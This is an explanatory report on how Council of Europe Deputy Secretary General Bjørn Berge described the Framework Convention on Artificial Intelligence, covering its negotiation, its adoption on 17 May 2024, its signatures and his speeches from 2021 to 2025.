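# Bjørn Berge on the adoption of the Council of Europe's AI convention, May 2024

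## The adoption on 17 May 2024 and who spoke for the Council of Europe

Bjørn Berge is a Norwegian diplomat who was Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, from March 2021 until September 2026. The organisation's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law where governments and companies use AI. In a 2025 speech in Seoul, the Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, Berge called it "the first binding international treaty" on the subject and said it was "designed precisely to anchor these shared standards" in law.

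The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. The statement the Council published that day came from Secretary General Marija Pejčinović Burić of Croatia, Berge's superior. There is no known statement by Berge from that day, or any on the treaty from March to September 2024. His known statements on the Convention are from the negotiations or after that summer.

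### The Council and its two senior officials

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, but the two are easy to confuse because two EU institutions have almost the same name as the Council. Hanne Juncher (2024), the Council director responsible for the rule of law, called it "quite distinct from the European Union" in *OECD-African Union (AU) Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue*, and pointed out that states outside the organisation can join its treaties. Every EU country belongs to the Council of Europe, as do the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Ukraine and others. The difference matters for AI because the European Parliament had approved the EU's own AI rules in March 2024, two months before the Convention's adoption. Those rules are EU legislation, while the Convention is a treaty that binds only states that choose to join it.

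The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the Council's decisions. The ministers hold an annual session, and the chair rotates among the member states. The Parliamentary Assembly, a separate body of members of national parliaments, had called for a binding instrument on AI and gave an opinion on the draft Convention, but could not adopt the treaty.

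The Secretary General runs the organisation and speaks for it publicly. The deputy helps manage its work and stands in when the Secretary General cannot act. The Assembly elects both. For the deputy, the Committee of Ministers first draws up a shortlist, as the Council of Europe's *Appointment of candidates for the election of the Deputy Secretary General* (2026) shows for the most recent election, and the Assembly then votes. Berge therefore had his own elected mandate, but his job gave him no special claim to speak when the Secretary General was present.

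His career had prepared him well for that sort of role. According to Biteback Publishing's short biography, *Bjorn Berge*, he advised Norway's prime minister on international affairs and wrote speeches for three Norwegian foreign ministers. He was later secretary to the Committee of Ministers, which adopted the Convention. He became Deputy Secretary General on 1 March 2021. On 23 June 2026 the Assembly elected the Dutch diplomat Tanja Gonggrijp to replace him (Council of Europe, 2026), and she took office on 1 September.

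Pejčinović Burić left earlier, when her five-year term ran out in September 2024. Alain Berset of Switzerland took over on 18 September, a date that Agence Europe's *Alain Berset, first Swiss to become Secretary General of Council of Europe* gave in advance. The Convention was therefore adopted and opened for signature during her last months in office.

### The making of the treaty and what it asks of states

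Adopting a treaty of this kind fixes its wording but binds no state. Negotiators first agree on a text, which the organisation's governing body then adopts. The treaty next opens for signature, and a government signs to show that it intends to join. A state consents to be bound only when it ratifies the treaty, usually after domestic approval, and the treaty does not enter into force for any state until enough have ratified it.

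Work on the Convention began in 2019, when an ad hoc committee started to examine whether a binding instrument on AI was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over in 2022 and drafted the text, according to the Council of Europe overview of its work on AI. The 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Union and eleven non-members, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part. At a summit in Reykjavík in 2023, the member states' leaders told the organisation to finish the text as a priority.

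The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) approved the draft convention on 14 March 2024, the last day of a four-day meeting in Strasbourg. A set of Council of Europe slides describes the decision as unanimous, though this refers only to governments. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) also records a statement from the European network of national human rights institutions, which was unhappy with the draft's contents and with how the CAI had examined it. The committee took note of the statement and sent the text to the Committee of Ministers.

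The Council of Europe adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Its announcement that day lists ten signatories: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. According to the announcement, five signatories, including at least three Council members, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January, for example, the Convention would bind those five from 1 May.

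None of this had happened by 17 May 2024, so no government was yet bound by the Convention when the Council called it "legally binding" that day. The phrase described the type of instrument, as opposed to a declaration or a set of guidelines.

As a framework convention, the treaty sets binding general aims and leaves states some choice in how to meet them. According to the Council of Europe's press release of 17 May, states that join must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to decommissioning. This applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state may accept the Convention's provisions directly or take different measures to comply. The Council attributed this option to differences between legal systems. Governments must assess and reduce the risks of AI, and consider a ban or moratorium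 on uses that may be incompatible with human rights. They must also ensure accountability for harm, protect equality and privacy, and keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and processes, such as courts and elections. People whose rights are harmed must have a legal remedy, and anyone interacting with an AI system must be told that they are doing so. Each state needs an independent body to oversee compliance, and a Conference of the Parties monitors how members carry out the treaty. National security, defence and most research are wholly or partly exempt from these duties.

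### What the Council said on 17 May

The delegations adopted the Convention without debate. Dominique Hasler, the foreign minister of Liechtenstein, chaired the sitting. According to the Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe, Strasbourg* (2024), she told the delegations that by adopting the agenda they would also adopt the decisions listed under its main items, one of which was the Convention. She asked for comments on the agenda, received none, and declared the agenda and the decisions adopted.

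The speeches came afterwards, in a discussion that also covered Russia's war against Ukraine and relations with the EU. More than fifty people spoke. Pejčinović Burić was the first after the chair, and Berge did not speak. The attendance list names only her for the Council's secretariat, but it is a list of heads of delegation, so Berge may well have been present. Because the Secretary General was there and spoke, she did not need a deputy to stand in for her.

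The press release presented the Convention to the public as the first of its kind. Its opening sentence calls the Convention the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" aimed at ensuring respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. Read strictly, this means the first binding treaty with that purpose, which is a narrower claim than being the first binding treaty to touch on AI at all. The headline omits this limit and calls the Convention the "first international treaty on artificial intelligence".

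In the statement quoted in the press release, Pejčinović Burić called the Convention "a first-of-its-kind, global treaty" and presented it as an answer to the need for a legal standard supported by states on different continents. She did not use the word "binding" in that statement. The best-known phrase of the day is therefore the organisation's unsigned wording, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to her, let alone to Berge.

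News agencies quickly repeated the claim, mostly without its qualification. The Agence France-Presse report that ran in Courthouse News as *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* states as fact that the Convention is the first binding treaty "governing the use of artificial intelligence". It also repeats the press release's mistake of giving the Secretary General's surname as "Pejcinovic", without "Burić". Véronique Leblanc's report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI*, went further by dropping "binding" and calling the Convention the "first international legal instrument aiming to regulate AI". The Saudi Gazette's headline, *Council of Europe adopts first binding international AI treaty* (2024), presents the claim as fact, but the article says the Council was "claiming" to have the first binding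 treaty on the technology. These reports appeared within days of the adoption and drew on the Council's own announcement, so they show how widely the claim spread but are not further evidence that it is true.

Pejčinović Burić used similar language before and after the adoption. A Council of Europe statement in March describes the finished text as a "first-of-a-kind treaty". The Council's page does not name the speaker, so the words could be misattributed, but a blog post of 23 March that reproduces the press release, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law Framework Convention* (2024), identifies them as hers. The same statement explains that by "global" the Council meant the treaty would be "open to the world". This refers to who may join and gives little indication of how many states will.

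A month after the adoption, Pejčinović Burić (2024) made the stronger claim in her own name. In *EuroDIG 2024*, a speech to an internet governance conference in Vilnius on 19 June, she called the Convention "the first international legally binding treaty in this area". She grouped it with two older Council treaties that non-European states can also join, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection. She also acknowledged that a general treaty would not be enough, and promised further instruments for particular sectors, starting with bias and discrimination.

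By the signing in September, the Council's headline had become "first ever global treaty on AI". Pejčinović Burić was a little more cautious in her statement that day, describing the Convention as an open treaty "with a potentially global reach". She said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly.

### Berge from March to September 2024

Searches in English and French for speeches and interviews, and of the Council of Europe's website, found one record linking Berge to the Convention in these months. On 12 June he met Carlo Nordio, the Italian justice minister. Most of the meeting concerned accountability for Russia's aggression against Ukraine, but the Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General meets Italian Justice Minister* (2024) mentions the new Convention, soon to open for signature, among the other topics on the agenda. The notice does not quote Berge.

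Other people spoke at the events where Berge might have been expected to speak. At the CAI's final negotiating session in March, Juncher and the committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, made the opening remarks. Four days after the adoption, the Council held a workshop with its partners from the technology industry. The programme, the Council of Europe's *Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law* (2024), lists Juncher and another director, Claudia Luciani, as opening the event, and Patrick Penninckx, who headed the department for digital development, as presenting the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Discours 2024* (2024), a list of the Secretary General's speeches, includes an address by Pejčinović Burić for the signing ceremony on 5 September.

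Berge gave speeches on other subjects that summer. On 4 July, two months before the convention was signed in Vilnius, he was in the city for a conference on social rights. In his speech, *High-level Conference on the European Social Charter*, he named "the rise of AI", climate change and an ageing or shifting population as developments that can leave people feeling marginalised, but he did not mention the treaty. On 12 September, a week after the first ten signatures, he addressed associations of local and regional authorities in Strasbourg. That speech, *Conference of national associations of local and regional authorities*, covered democratic backsliding, Ukraine and the work of local government, and did not mention AI.

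Berge had spoken about the treaty during the negotiations and did so again later, so AI was not outside his brief. The Secretary General probably kept the big occasions for herself, while specialists took the technical ones. The search also did not cover his posts on X. The Council of Europe page for the Deputy Secretary General linked to an account there in the summer of 2024, which may include a short message about the adoption.

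## What Berge said while the treaty was being negotiated, 2022 to 2023

Berge was arguing for international rules on AI before the committee that drafted the Convention existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Journey 2021 Conference* (2021), a speech he gave in Moscow on 10 November 2021, he said that AI "cannot be regulated effectively by any one government alone", since the web and the technology around it are international by nature. He said effective regulation would need harmonised rules, legal protection and some way to check compliance. The member states' foreign ministers had asked the Council to look at a plan that combined a "legally-binding, transversal instrument", meaning a general one that covers AI in every field, with narrower instruments for particular sectors, which might or might not bind states. Berge expected negotiations on the general instrument to start the following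 spring.

In the same speech he praised Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, as the "first legally binding international instrument in its field". He was describing the Council's treaties this way well before it had one on AI.

### Two speeches in Rome, 4 April 2022

Berge gave both of his Rome speeches on Monday 4 April 2022. He first addressed a high-level event at the Farnesina, Italy's foreign ministry. He then opened the inaugural meeting of the CAI, which the Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2022) set for 3 pm. Italy, which chaired the Committee of Ministers at the time, hosted both events.

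The guests at the ministry came from the European Commission, universities, industry and Italian public life. One speaker, Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft, expressed the company's support for a binding instrument, according to the Council of Europe's *Global solutions to Artificial Intelligence challenges*. In his address, *High Level Segment*, Berge spoke mostly about public fears of AI and little about its benefits. He began with books and films about AI, which he said sometimes showed "the great things that technology might achieve" but more often showed it taking control of people's lives. He said people worried that AI would take their jobs, their privacy and their "sense of human connection", and called these worries "often perfectly reasonable".

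He then said that the Council's existing standards, rooted in the European Convention on Human Rights, already applied to every part of life, online and offline. He listed what the organisation had built on them: treaties on data protection and cybercrime, recommendations on internet companies, algorithms and e-voting, and an ethical charter for the use of AI in courts. He called a legal framework for AI the "main challenge" but did not explain what the existing instruments failed to cover.

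Berge was hopeful but not certain about the framework's legal status. He wanted a "new framework convention that can be a platform for co-operation", like the Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime, and added, "I hope that this is what we can now work towards." He used the word "binding" once, when he credited the earlier ad hoc committee with the main elements of a "possible, legally binding instrument". The Council's account of the event quotes his call for a new convention but omits his statement of hope, so readers would have thought he was more certain than he was.

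Russia had invaded Ukraine in February and lost its membership of the Council in March. Berge told the guests that the war was not directly connected to their subject, but he treated it as a reason to strengthen international cooperation and presented the coming negotiations as an example.

In the afternoon Berge spoke about regulatory restraint to the committee itself, mostly officials whom the member states had sent to negotiate. In his *Opening of the First Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI an emerging technology "with much to offer the world" in business, science and industry, and named no specific danger. He said the aim was "to regulate as much as necessary, not as much as possible". The instrument should neither over-regulate nor stifle innovation, and he believed the member states wanted the same. He was partly restating the committee's terms of reference,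 the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), which asked for a framework "conducive to innovation".

He also gave the committee an argument for a new instrument that he had not made at the ministry. "National initiatives, ethical standards and non-binding guidance are simply not enough", he said, in a "competitive, cross-border, commercial environment". He did not explain why, but he presumably meant that a company following a voluntary code bears costs that its rivals can avoid, and that a national law may not apply to a rival abroad. Common rules would give developers and users what Berge called "a level playing field". This argument is about competition as much as rights, and it supports a binding treaty more directly than the public's fears do.

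Berge told the members that the committee's work "could result in a legally binding convention", but that the ministers would decide on the final aim in Turin on 20 May. He described that aim as "hopefully a new convention, but this we need a decision on".

Berge went on to say that there was a clear mandate to negotiate a final text by the autumn of 2023. This matched the Council of Europe's deadline of 15 November 2023. Berge left the form of the text open, as did the terms of reference, which called for an "appropriate legal framework" that "can be composed of" a binding general instrument, along with binding or non-binding instruments for specific sectors.

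Berge also wanted the work to be "expert driven", with contributions from AI specialists, businesses and civil society. These groups could advise, but only the member states could vote. The European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and Israel could send representatives but had no vote.

Berge asked the members to avoid duplicating the work of other organisations. He named recommendations by UNESCO and the OECD, a European Commission white paper, and the Commission's proposals on digital markets and digital services. He did not mention the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, although it was almost a year old and covered many of the same issues as the planned treaty.

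### The ministers choose a binding treaty

Within two days, by the end of its meeting on 6 April, the committee had unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument open to interested states outside the Council, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). The list records only that the committee took note of Berge's speech, so there is no sign that he changed anyone's mind.

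The ministers welcomed the recommendation in Turin, but four days later the committee's steering group heard that they were still discussing what kind of instrument it should be, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022). The decision came on 30 June 2022, when the Committee of Ministers told the CAI to draw up a "legally binding instrument of a transversal nature", in the form of a convention or framework convention.

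That instruction appears in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022), which reproduces a European Commission proposal from that August. The Commission was asking for permission to negotiate on the EU's behalf, and it described the future treaty as "the first legally binding international agreement on AI". This was more than a year before Berge's earliest known description of the treaty as a first of any kind.

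### Vienna and Kyoto, autumn 2023

Berge did not call the planned treaty binding in any of his three known speeches from the autumn of 2023, although after June 2022 he could have done so without going beyond what the ministers had decided.

He gave the earliest of these speeches at the International Digital Security Forum (IDSF) in Vienna, on 19 September according to the IDSF's *Conference Programme* (2023). In *Remarks by Bjørn Berge, Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe*, he described AI more concretely than he had in Rome. He said it could find patterns in medical data, make businesses more efficient and take over dangerous tasks. It could also extend mass surveillance, discriminate in the job adverts it showed people, and replace human decisions in highly sensitive settings, with no clarity about who was responsible when something went wrong.

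Berge told the forum that the treaty would apply wherever AI was in use, but he declined to predict its contents, saying "I will not pre-conclude on anything". He called Convention 108 and its updated version the only legally binding international treaties on privacy and data protection, but did not call the AI treaty "first" or "binding". He was blunter about innovation than in Rome, saying "Regulation for its own sake is never a good thing", though he thought regulation that protects fundamental rights certainly was.

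During the negotiations, Berge gave his fullest account of the treaty at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 8 October 2023. The forum is a United Nations meeting on internet policy open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. He spoke at a session on AI, human rights and democratic values, which Thomas Schneider, the CAI's chair, moderated.

In his *Internet Governance Forum* speech, Berge listed AI's benefits as relief from repetitive work, medical and scientific breakthroughs, and better decisions based on large amounts of data, "eliminating human error". His concerns were bias, the use of personal data, responsibility for technical failures, criminal attacks on election systems, and the spread of hate speech and disinformation.

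The claim about human error was the weakest part of this list. Ivana Bartoletti, co-author of a new Council study on bias in AI, spoke straight after him and gave examples of automated decisions going wrong. Women had received less credit because women had traditionally earned less, and benefit systems had wrongly identified families as likely fraudsters. She also warned that bias is harder to notice and challenge once it is in software, according to captions of the Internet Governance Forum session *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023).

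Berge again started from existing law. This time he showed how it could adapt by citing a case in which the European Court of Human Rights held online news portals liable for users' comments if they failed to remove clearly unlawful ones promptly. "But we need to go further still on AI specifically", he continued. As in Rome, he did not name a harm that the existing treaties could not deal with.

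In Vienna, Berge described the planned treaty as based on existing human rights and rule of law standards, and said its aim was "legal certainty", including in public administration, courts and police investigations. In Kyoto, he wanted common principles for the design, development and use of AI systems. He did not ask for new rights in either speech. He seems to have wanted states to agree on what existing rights require when a public authority or a company uses AI, so that people would not have to wait for courts to decide case by case.

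In Kyoto, Berge also called the treaty the first of its kind. Schneider opened the session by introducing himself as chair of the negotiations on "the first binding AI Treaty". A few minutes later, Berge described it as a "far-reaching and first-of-its-kind international treaty, a Framework Convention". The captions, which may contain errors, have nearly the same wording. Schneider's claim was more specific because it named both the treaty's subject and its legal force. Berge's description did not specify what "kind" he meant or include the word "binding".

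He may have thought it unnecessary, since the ministers had decided on a binding treaty long before. He also told the session that a "stand-alone, non-binding" method for assessing the risks and impact of AI systems would follow the treaty, which implies that the treaty itself would be binding. The method was HUDERIA. In May 2022 the CAI's secretariat had still planned to attach it to the treaty as an appendix.

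The Council's press office shortened his description. The Council of Europe's *Deputy Secretary General at IGF* (2023) quotes him as speaking of a "first-of-its-kind framework convention", without the words "international treaty". Readers who did not know that a framework convention is a treaty would have had little idea of its legal force. Pejčinović Burić also used "first-of-its-kind" on the day of the adoption.

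Berge did not repeat the claim the next day. His *Opening statement by the DSG at the Opening Session for Stakeholders* mentioned "an international treaty" without using the words "first" or "binding", so the claim was not yet a fixed part of how he talked about the treaty.

Berge put more effort into recruiting countries in Kyoto than he had in Rome, where he had wanted a framework that reached across Europe "and even beyond". He named the non-European states already involved, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay, which had joined that week. He also appealed to other governments in the audience to take part, and predicted that they would "most likely" go on to sign.

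His main reason, which he had also given in Moscow, was that problems that cross borders need solutions that cross them too. He added that countries could learn from one another's experience of regulating AI. He cited the Budapest Convention as evidence that the approach worked. Berge told the forum on 9 October that 68 countries had joined it and more than 100 had drawn on it for their own laws. A Council treaty could therefore influence states that never ratified it. He also cared about the organisation's standing. In Vienna he had called the applications from non-European countries for observer status "a recognition of the relevance of our work".

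In both Kyoto speeches, Berge gave May 2024 as the target for finishing the negotiations. The committee could no longer meet its original deadline of November 2023. Patrick Penninckx, a senior Council official, had told its members that the work would run into 2024, according to a Council of Europe meeting report (2023).

On 9 October Berge also said he wanted the remaining months to produce a treaty "as strong, relevant and global as possible". This was his clearest statement of his aims for that period. Those aims can conflict, because a treaty that many different governments can accept may have to require less of each of them, and he did not say which aim he would give up first.

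## How Berge described the treaty after its adoption, 2024 to 2025

Berge gave his first known speech on the finished Convention on 18 November 2024, six months after the ministers adopted it. He spoke at the University of Warsaw, at a conference on new technologies, democracy and human rights. Berge's *12th edition of the Warsaw Dialogue for Democracy* (2024) is his fullest known case for the treaty. In the shorter speeches that followed, he said less about why states needed it and more about getting them to ratify it.

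### The argument in Warsaw

Before turning to AI, Berge discussed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, populism and disinformation, and then the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. The court treats that treaty as a "living instrument" and interprets its old, general wording in light of present conditions. Berge cited four judgments to show that it had done this with new technology.

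In *Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), the court accepted that a news portal could be liable for offensive comments on its site, a point Berge had also made in Kyoto. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (both 2021) concerned bulk interception, in which a state collects large quantities of cross-border communications. The court required "end to end" safeguards against abuse, including supervision and review. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned facial recognition used to identify protesters. In Berge's summary, such use must meet a "pressing social need" and be necessary in a democracy.

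Facial recognition is a use of AI, so *Glukhin* shows that human rights law already limited some AI before the Convention existed. Berge added that these rulings bring national laws closer together, because authorities in every member state must respect them. He said only that there "must also be a tailored, multilateral approach", so that society could benefit from innovation without fearing it. He did not say where the case law fell short, though it could be used to argue against a new treaty. One likely shortcoming is that a court can rule only after someone has brought a case, and the Strasbourg court has no authority over the United States or Japan.

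He then described what the Council's treaties had done in two narrower fields. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, adopted in 2001, sets out measures to help national authorities fight online crime, protect victims and prosecute offenders. Its criminal provisions were written to cover future technology as well as what existed at the time. Berge said it had 76 parties, eight more than he had counted in Kyoto a year earlier, and that the Council had given technical help to 130 countries. Convention 108 and its updated version, 108+, cover personal data. Under them, he said, governments that use people's data must show that doing so is legitimate, necessary and proportionate. As an example of the danger, he cited Pegasus, spyware apparently found on the phones of journalists and several European leaders.

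Berge hoped the AI treaty's "positive impact" would be felt "just like" that of these older treaties. The Budapest Convention is good evidence that a Council treaty can spread well beyond Europe and stay useful for more than twenty years. It is weaker evidence about what the AI treaty would change, because it covers specific crimes and how states help each other investigate them, rather than general aims.

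Berge called the Budapest Convention "the only legally binding instrument in its field" and made the same claim for Conventions 108 and 108+ on privacy and data, but he did not use the word "binding" for the AI treaty. In the same speech, he welcomed a United Nations treaty on cybercrime that he expected the General Assembly to adopt soon. The Budapest Convention would then no longer be the only binding instrument in its field.

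Berge named three harms from AI. He said AI-assisted interference threatened elections in a year when more than half of the world's population was voting. Banks, insurers and employers could discriminate against ethnic minorities or LGBTI people because their AI systems identified these groups and were biased against them. AI in the courts could endanger the right to a fair trial, including "equality of arms", the principle that neither side should be at a serious disadvantage in presenting its case.

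Berge accepted that narrower instruments could deal with particular AI risks, and said the Council had tried to write some. He argued for a general treaty because AI was spreading across society and could breach "the rights of millions at the single press of a button". States therefore needed a "transversal approach", he said, covering every sector and the whole life of an AI system.

This came closer than anything he had said in Rome or Kyoto to explaining what existing law could not do. Lending is an example of what he probably meant. If a bank's model is biased, each rejected applicant would have to discover the bias and then complain, while the model kept rejecting others. A duty to assess the risks of such systems could prevent some of this. The argument supports early regulation, but it does not show that it has to be international. In Warsaw, he applied his usual point about cross-border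 problems only to cybercrime.

Berge called the convention a "first-of-its kind international legal treaty", designed to apply "across all aspects of life where AI is in use". He had used nearly the same phrase in Kyoto. "All aspects of life" was too broad, because the treaty exempts national security, defence and most research.

He also argued that the treaty's "strength comes from the process from which it was created". Governments from outside Europe had helped to negotiate it, and civil society, academics and large internet companies had also taken part. He did not mention that wide participation can weaken a treaty's requirements.

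Two of the negotiators described that trade-off a month later in Riyadh, according to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024). David Fairchild of Canada said the text could have been stronger or weaker. Mauricio Gibson of the United Kingdom said too much prescription might have made it hard for many countries to join.

Berge ended his account of the treaty by saying that eleven "parties" (he meant signatories) had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Five ratifications would bring it into force, and he said, "I believe that this will happen very soon". He did not name any government that was close to ratifying or mention that at least three of the five ratifications had to come from Council members.

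### Riyadh to Lillestrøm, December 2024 to June 2025

Berge was also due to speak at the Riyadh session on 15 December 2024, but he does not seem to have done so. The Internet Governance Forum programme lists him as keynote speaker, to present the Convention and its significance as "the world's first legally binding instrument on AI" (the organisers' wording). In the captions, Thomas Schneider opens the session and turns straight to the Australian ambassador. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #59 The 1st international treaty on AI* (2024), a separate record of the session, does not list Berge among the speakers. The plan had probably changed by two days before the session, when the Council of Europe (2024) published a notice that names Schneider as moderator and does not mention Berge.

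In Riyadh, Fairchild and the Turkish official Işıl Selen Denemeç both called the treaty legally binding. A reader who saw only the programme could easily think Berge used the phrase there, almost a year before his first known use of anything like it.

On 13 February 2025 he spoke in Strasbourg at an exchange of views on human rights with the United Nations, attended by the president of the UN Human Rights Council and experts from national capitals. In *United Nations exchange of views (human rights questions)*, Berge gave the Cybercrime Convention and the AI Convention as two examples of the Council having "risen to the occasion" when technology tested it. This is his last known comparison of the two treaties. He stressed that the Council's treaties were open to states from every region, but did not call the AI treaty "first" or "binding". He also reported that Canada and Japan had just signed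 it in Paris. A Council of Europe notice says eleven others had signed earlier, which matches the figure he gave in Warsaw.

Two months later, on 9 April 2025, Berge began asking for ratifications at a side event for members of the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, who could press for ratification in their own parliaments. His *Side-event “Legal certainty and trust in AI”* opens with a Norwegian who typed his own name into ChatGPT and got the false answer that he had killed his two sons and was serving 21 years in prison. Berge said the man filed a complaint for defamation, "but the damage was done".

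He used the story to introduce legal certainty, the subject of the event, then discussed biased hiring, chatbots that fail to understand a migrant's accent, and fake stories before elections. He did not explain what the Convention would have done for the Norwegian, who already had somewhere to complain. He said the treaty took a "risk-based approach", helping states to assess harm and apply clear rules "grounded in existing laws and principles". This fits what he had said during the negotiations, when he asked for common principles rather than new rights.

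Berge called the Convention "the first international treaty of its kind" and said 15 parties had signed. The four new signatories that year were Liechtenstein, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. He then made what he called a special request, to "help move the ratification process forward."

The Council's reports of the event contain a more urgent version. The headline of the Council of Europe's *Parliamentarians can promote responsible AI governance* (2025) quotes him as saying "Let's make sure our new AI Convention quickly enters into force!" A longer report, the Council of Europe's *Legal Certainty and Trust in AI* (2025), quotes the same sentence and another about the duties of parliamentarians. Neither sentence is in the published speech, although the Council marked that text "as delivered". He may have said them in the discussion, or a press officer may have worked from an earlier draft.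 The longer report also calls the Convention "the world's first legally binding treaty on AI", but does not attribute those words to Berge.

On 23 June 2025, Berge gave a short talk on equality in AI at the Internet Governance Forum in Lillestrøm, in his native Norway. He pointed out that women make up 22% of the AI workforce and linked this to how fair AI systems are. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #245 Advancing Equality and Inclusion in AI* (2025), he described the Convention as "the first international treaty placing AI under the rule of law" and said it also served equality and human rights.

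He also said that the treaty, "together with the EU AI Act", offered a legal foundation for AI that upholds rights. The Council of Europe's *Participants from 170 countries meet in Norway* quotes this passage too. In Rome in 2022 he had listed several EU proposals without mentioning the AI Act, so naming it alongside the treaty was a change. He added that "rules alone are not enough", and that equality bodies, national human rights institutions and civil society had to help monitor AI systems.

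In a panel on disinformation the same day, he was asked twice how to respond to the problem. According to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Losing the Information Space* (2025), he talked about media literacy, fact-checking, the Cybercrime Convention and the EU's Digital Services Act. Neither answer mentioned the AI treaty, though in Warsaw he had put election interference first among AI's harms. He also passed on an idea from young people at a Council event, that governments might need a new convention on disinformation and foreign influence. That suggests he did not expect the AI treaty to solve the problem.

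### Seoul and HUDERIA

Berge's next known speech on the treaty was on 2 December 2025, at a summit on AI standards in Seoul. Three bodies that write technical standards organised the summit, and about 300 senior figures attended, according to the Council of Europe. Technical standards specify things like how to test a product or measure its reliability, and companies can usually choose whether to follow them.

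He proposed that the Convention set the legal principles and the standards bodies "build the operational detail" that made them work in practice. He said the treaty did not duplicate the engineers' work. He also made a new claim, that the Convention had for the first time explicitly anchored technical ideas such as reliability, risk management and oversight across a system's life in international law.

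Berge relied on HUDERIA, the assessment method he had promised in Kyoto, to connect the two kinds of work. The CAI had adopted it in November 2024, and Schneider had explained in Riyadh how it fitted with the treaty. The Convention states its risk assessment requirements only in general terms because its drafters wanted it to last ten or twenty years. HUDERIA adds about 20 pages of non-binding guidance, and a more detailed document with questionnaires was to follow in 2025.

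In Seoul, Berge reported that the Council had adopted a "HUDERIA Model" that year, with concrete guidance on risk assessment and oversight. This was presumably the document Schneider had promised. Berge said both public bodies and companies could use the method, and that the Council was offering training in it to partners in Asia, Africa and the Americas.

HUDERIA is voluntary, so a company can apply it in a country that has never signed the Convention, and a state that ratifies the Convention can assess risks another way. The method could therefore spread faster than the treaty, and could do so without giving anyone a new legal right. Berge spoke of the two as a single package, a "crucial bridge between human rights and technical standards", and did not discuss what would happen if states took up the training but not the treaty.

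He told the summit that the Convention was "now in the process of ratification" and urged all states to sign and ratify it. He named the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay as examples of countries that had signed.

### London and the word "binding"

Berge made his strongest known statement on 15 December 2025, when he helped to open a conference on AI organised by the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) at the UK Parliament. According to the Council of Europe, one of the conference's aims was to build support for the Convention. Berge's *Parliamentary Conference on Artificial Intelligence organised by PACE* (2025) lists more dangers than he did in Warsaw, including AI-designed viruses that could become plagues, the electricity that AI consumes, and deepfake videos of Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, which he had also mentioned in Seoul.

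He called the Convention "the first ever binding international treaty on Artificial Intelligence", designed to turn democratic values into "enforceable obligations". By then he had described the treaty in several ways:

| Date | Audience | Berge's description of the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Democracy conference, Warsaw | "first-of-its kind international legal treaty" |
| 13 February 2025 | UN exchange of views, Strasbourg | "Our recent Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence" |
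| 9 April 2025 | Parliamentarians, Strasbourg | "the first international treaty of its kind" |
| 23 June 2025 | Internet Governance Forum, Lillestrøm | "the first international treaty placing AI under the rule of law" |
| 2 December 2025 | AI standards summit, Seoul | "the first binding international treaty designed precisely to anchor these shared standards" |
| 15 December 2025 | Parliamentarians and experts, London | "the first ever binding international treaty on Artificial Intelligence" |

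Until December 2025, Berge always qualified the word "first". "Of its kind" is a weak qualifier, because he never said which kind he meant. In Lillestrøm he tied the claim to the treaty's purpose, and the Seoul sentence can be read the same way, as a claim to be the first binding treaty meant to put these particular standards into law. In London he limited the claim only to binding treaties about AI. An earlier binding treaty on any aspect of AI would disprove the London claim, but not necessarily the others.

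Berge used the word "binding" only in the last two descriptions. The treaty's legal form had not changed. The ministers had chosen a binding instrument in 2022, and the Council's press office had used the word from the day of the adoption. The setting may explain his use of it in Seoul, because the word distinguishes a treaty from the voluntary standards that the summit's organisers write. The setting explains London less well, since Berge had also spoken to parliamentarians in April without using the word. He may have picked up the organisation's usual phrase.

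The texts of both December speeches are marked "Check against delivery", so Berge's spoken words may have differed. The Council marked the Warsaw speech and the two Strasbourg ones "as delivered". The evidence that he said "binding" aloud is therefore a little weaker than the evidence for his earlier phrases. Neither the Council's news item on London nor PACE's *London conference urges a stronger role for Europe’s parliaments in shaping AI* quotes the claim, though both quote other parts of his speech.

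In London, Berge said the Convention was "designed" to create "enforceable obligations". This described its aim, and two weeks earlier he had said it was still going through ratification. He did not explain that national courts and oversight bodies would do most of the enforcing.

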